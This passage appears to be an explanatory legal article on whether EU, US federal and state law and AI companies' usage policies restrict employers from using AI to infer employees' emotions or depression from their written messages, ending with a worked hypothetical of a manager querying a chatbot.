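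The Digital Omnibus on AI left these GDPR rules in place, although it lets more companies use special category data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR. A leaked draft of it would have limited special protection to data that directly reveal something sensitive, which could have excluded most inferences from text. The Commission dropped that limit before publishing the proposal.

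The published version of the proposal would let AI developers keep some leftover special category data if removing it took disproportionate effort, as long as they kept it out of the system's outputs. That would not help an employer trying to find out who is depressed. The proposal would also make it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract, which could weaken the protection of job applicants. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to these changes before they can take effect.

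### Personality tests and medical examinations in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The most important federal law here is the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which covers employers with at least 15 staff and limits when they can ask about people's health.

| Stage | Can the employer require a medical examination? |
|---|---|
| Before a job offer | No |
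| After an offer, before work starts | Yes, if everyone entering the same kind of job has one |
| During employment | Only if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity |

A personality test can count as a medical examination. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), three brothers sued a chain of rental shops that required staff to take a set of tests before being promoted. The tests included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which clinicians use to help diagnose mental illness. The company said it had used the MMPI only to measure personality and had not asked a psychologist to interpret the answers.

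The appeals court ruled for the brothers, holding that the MMPI was a medical examination because it was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness and its use was likely to harm the job prospects of people with mental disabilities. The company had also argued that one scale measured only a person's mood that day, but the judges doubted that any employer would want to refuse someone a promotion for feeling sad on the day of the test. Courts may similarly doubt a vendor that says its "low mood" score has nothing to do with depression.

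*Karraker* is a useful precedent, but it is binding only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it concerned a questionnaire that staff knowingly answered. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ADA at work, says in its guidance that tests of traits such as honesty are not medical examinations. A Big Five score would therefore usually be legal, but a depression or burnout score would be much riskier.

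Using a test that is not a medical examination can still violate the ADA if the test screens out people with disabilities and the employer cannot show that it is job-related. In guidance published in 2022, the EEOC gave the example of a test with questions about optimism, which could disadvantage an applicant with major depressive disorder. The agency removed the guidance from its website in January 2025, after a change of government. The removal did not change the law, but employers now have less guidance on how it applies to AI.

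The ADA also protects people whom an employer wrongly believes to have a disability. If software labels a healthy employee depressed and a manager fires them because of that label, the employee may have a claim. The GDPR may similarly protect someone who is wrongly flagged.

### Washington, California and Illinois

Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force since 2024, is clearer than most laws about inference. Its definition of consumer health data includes health information that a company derives from non-health data, including with machine learning. A shopping app would generally need customers' consent to infer from their messages that they were depressed, unless the inference was necessary for a service they had requested. It would need a separate, signed authorisation to sell that inference. Customers can sue as well as complain to the state. However, the law does not cover people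 acting as employees, so it does not protect staff from their employer.

California's privacy law covers employees and job applicants at larger companies. Under regulations in force since January 2026, these companies must assess the risks before they use automated processing to infer things such as mental health, reliability or performance from systematic observation of staff or applicants. Those already doing this have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment.

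From 1 January 2027, Californian companies must also tell people before using automated technology to make significant decisions about them, such as whether to hire or promote them. People will be able to ask how the technology worked and, with some exceptions, opt out of its use. These rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, so a company can avoid them by having a manager who understands the technology's score, considers other evidence and has the power to overrule the score.

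A second set of California rules, in force since October 2025, applies the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools. Under these rules, an automated test that draws out information about a disability can count as an unlawful medical inquiry.

Illinois passed a law on AI in therapy in August 2025, effective immediately. It bars companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, and bars those professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". Unlike the EU's ban, this rule isn't limited to biometric data, so it appears to cover software that reads a client's messages for signs of depression. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law doesn't prevent an office manager from analysing staff chats, because that isn't therapy. Since January 2026, a different Illinois law has required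 employers to tell staff when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and discipline.

The future of such state laws is uncertain. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, but a presidential order cannot repeal state laws.

Other state and national laws cover narrower questions, such as what a chatbot must do when a user mentions suicide or when an app counts as a medical device.

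### What AI companies forbid their customers to do

Some AI companies' rules go further than the EU's ban. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit inferring an individual's emotions in workplaces and education "except when necessary for medical or safety reasons". The wording closely follows the AI Act, but the rule isn't limited to biometric data and also applies to customers outside the EU. The policies also prohibit profiling people or inferring their sensitive attributes.

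Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, prohibits using its models to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It also prohibits tracking a person's "emotional state" without consent. These rules also apply outside work and education.

Microsoft's code of conduct for its enterprise AI services is less clear about text. It prohibits inferring emotional states from people's "physical, physiological, or behavioral characteristics", and its examples are facial expressions, facial movements and speech patterns. Writing is a kind of behaviour, so the rule could cover it, but a customer could argue from the examples that the rule covers only biometric data.

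These policies are part of a contract between the AI company and its customer. The company can warn a customer or close an account, but cannot impose a legal fine. An employee whose messages a manager has analysed is not a party to the contract and usually cannot enforce it.

Violations are also hard to detect. A request to assess staff morale looks much like a request to summarise a meeting, and some business customers have agreements that the AI company won't keep their data. The n8n template that has an OpenAI model predict employees' stress seems to conflict with OpenAI's policy. An employer could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, as Ding and colleagues did, and so avoid the large providers' checks.

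### A manager asks which staff seem depressed

Suppose a manager at a company with 60 staff copies three months of work chats into a chatbot and asks who seems depressed. The chatbot names two people. The manager is worried about them, tells nobody, and gives an important project to someone else.

| Rule | Does it forbid what the manager did? |
|---|---|
| AI Act's ban on inferring emotions | Probably not, because the chatbot analysed only words |
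| AI Act's high-risk duties | Not before 2 December 2027, and perhaps not then |
| GDPR | Almost certainly |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Quite possibly, but the question is largely untested |
| Washington's health data law | No, because it excludes employees |
| California's privacy rules | Not outright, but the company may need a risk assessment |
| Illinois's therapy law | No, because the manager is not offering therapy |
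| OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies | Yes, unless a medical or safety exception applies |

In the EU, the manager probably broke the law as soon as they asked the question, before they gave the project to anyone. The answer is health data about two named people, even if the chatbot is wrong about both. The staff had not consented, and the manager's concern for them does not fit any other exception in Article 9. The staff wrote those messages to do their jobs, so searching them for signs of illness is a secondary use. If the manager used a personal chatbot account, the company may also have disclosed its employees' messages to an outside firm without a proper contract.

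The high-risk duties are harder to apply because they depend on what a maker offers its system for. A general-purpose chatbot is not offered as a staff-monitoring product, but a company that turns one into a high-risk system can take on the maker's duties as well as the user's. That could happen from December 2027 if the manager ran the same check on everyone each month. A single question might not count, because the European Commission's draft refers to systems that monitor or evaluate workers "systematically".

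In the United States, the company would argue that it never examined anyone, because the manager only analysed messages the company already had. The employees could reply that the ADA restricts questions about disability as well as examinations. Under EEOC guidance, asking a co-worker, relative or doctor about an employee's disability counts as such a question, and a court might treat asking a chatbot the same way. The company would then need objective evidence that a medical condition was affecting someone's work or making them dangerous, and it had none before the manager searched everyone's chats.

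If the manager withheld the project from the employees believing they were depressed, they could argue that this was disability discrimination, whether or not the belief was true. This claim might be simpler because they would not have to prove that the chatbot had carried out a medical examination.

In the EU, employees can ask for a copy of the data their employer holds about them, complain to a regulator and seek compensation. In the United States, they can complain to the EEOC, usually within 180 or 300 days. The main obstacle in both places is finding out what happened, because the two employees know only that someone else got the project, and the manager can delete the chat.
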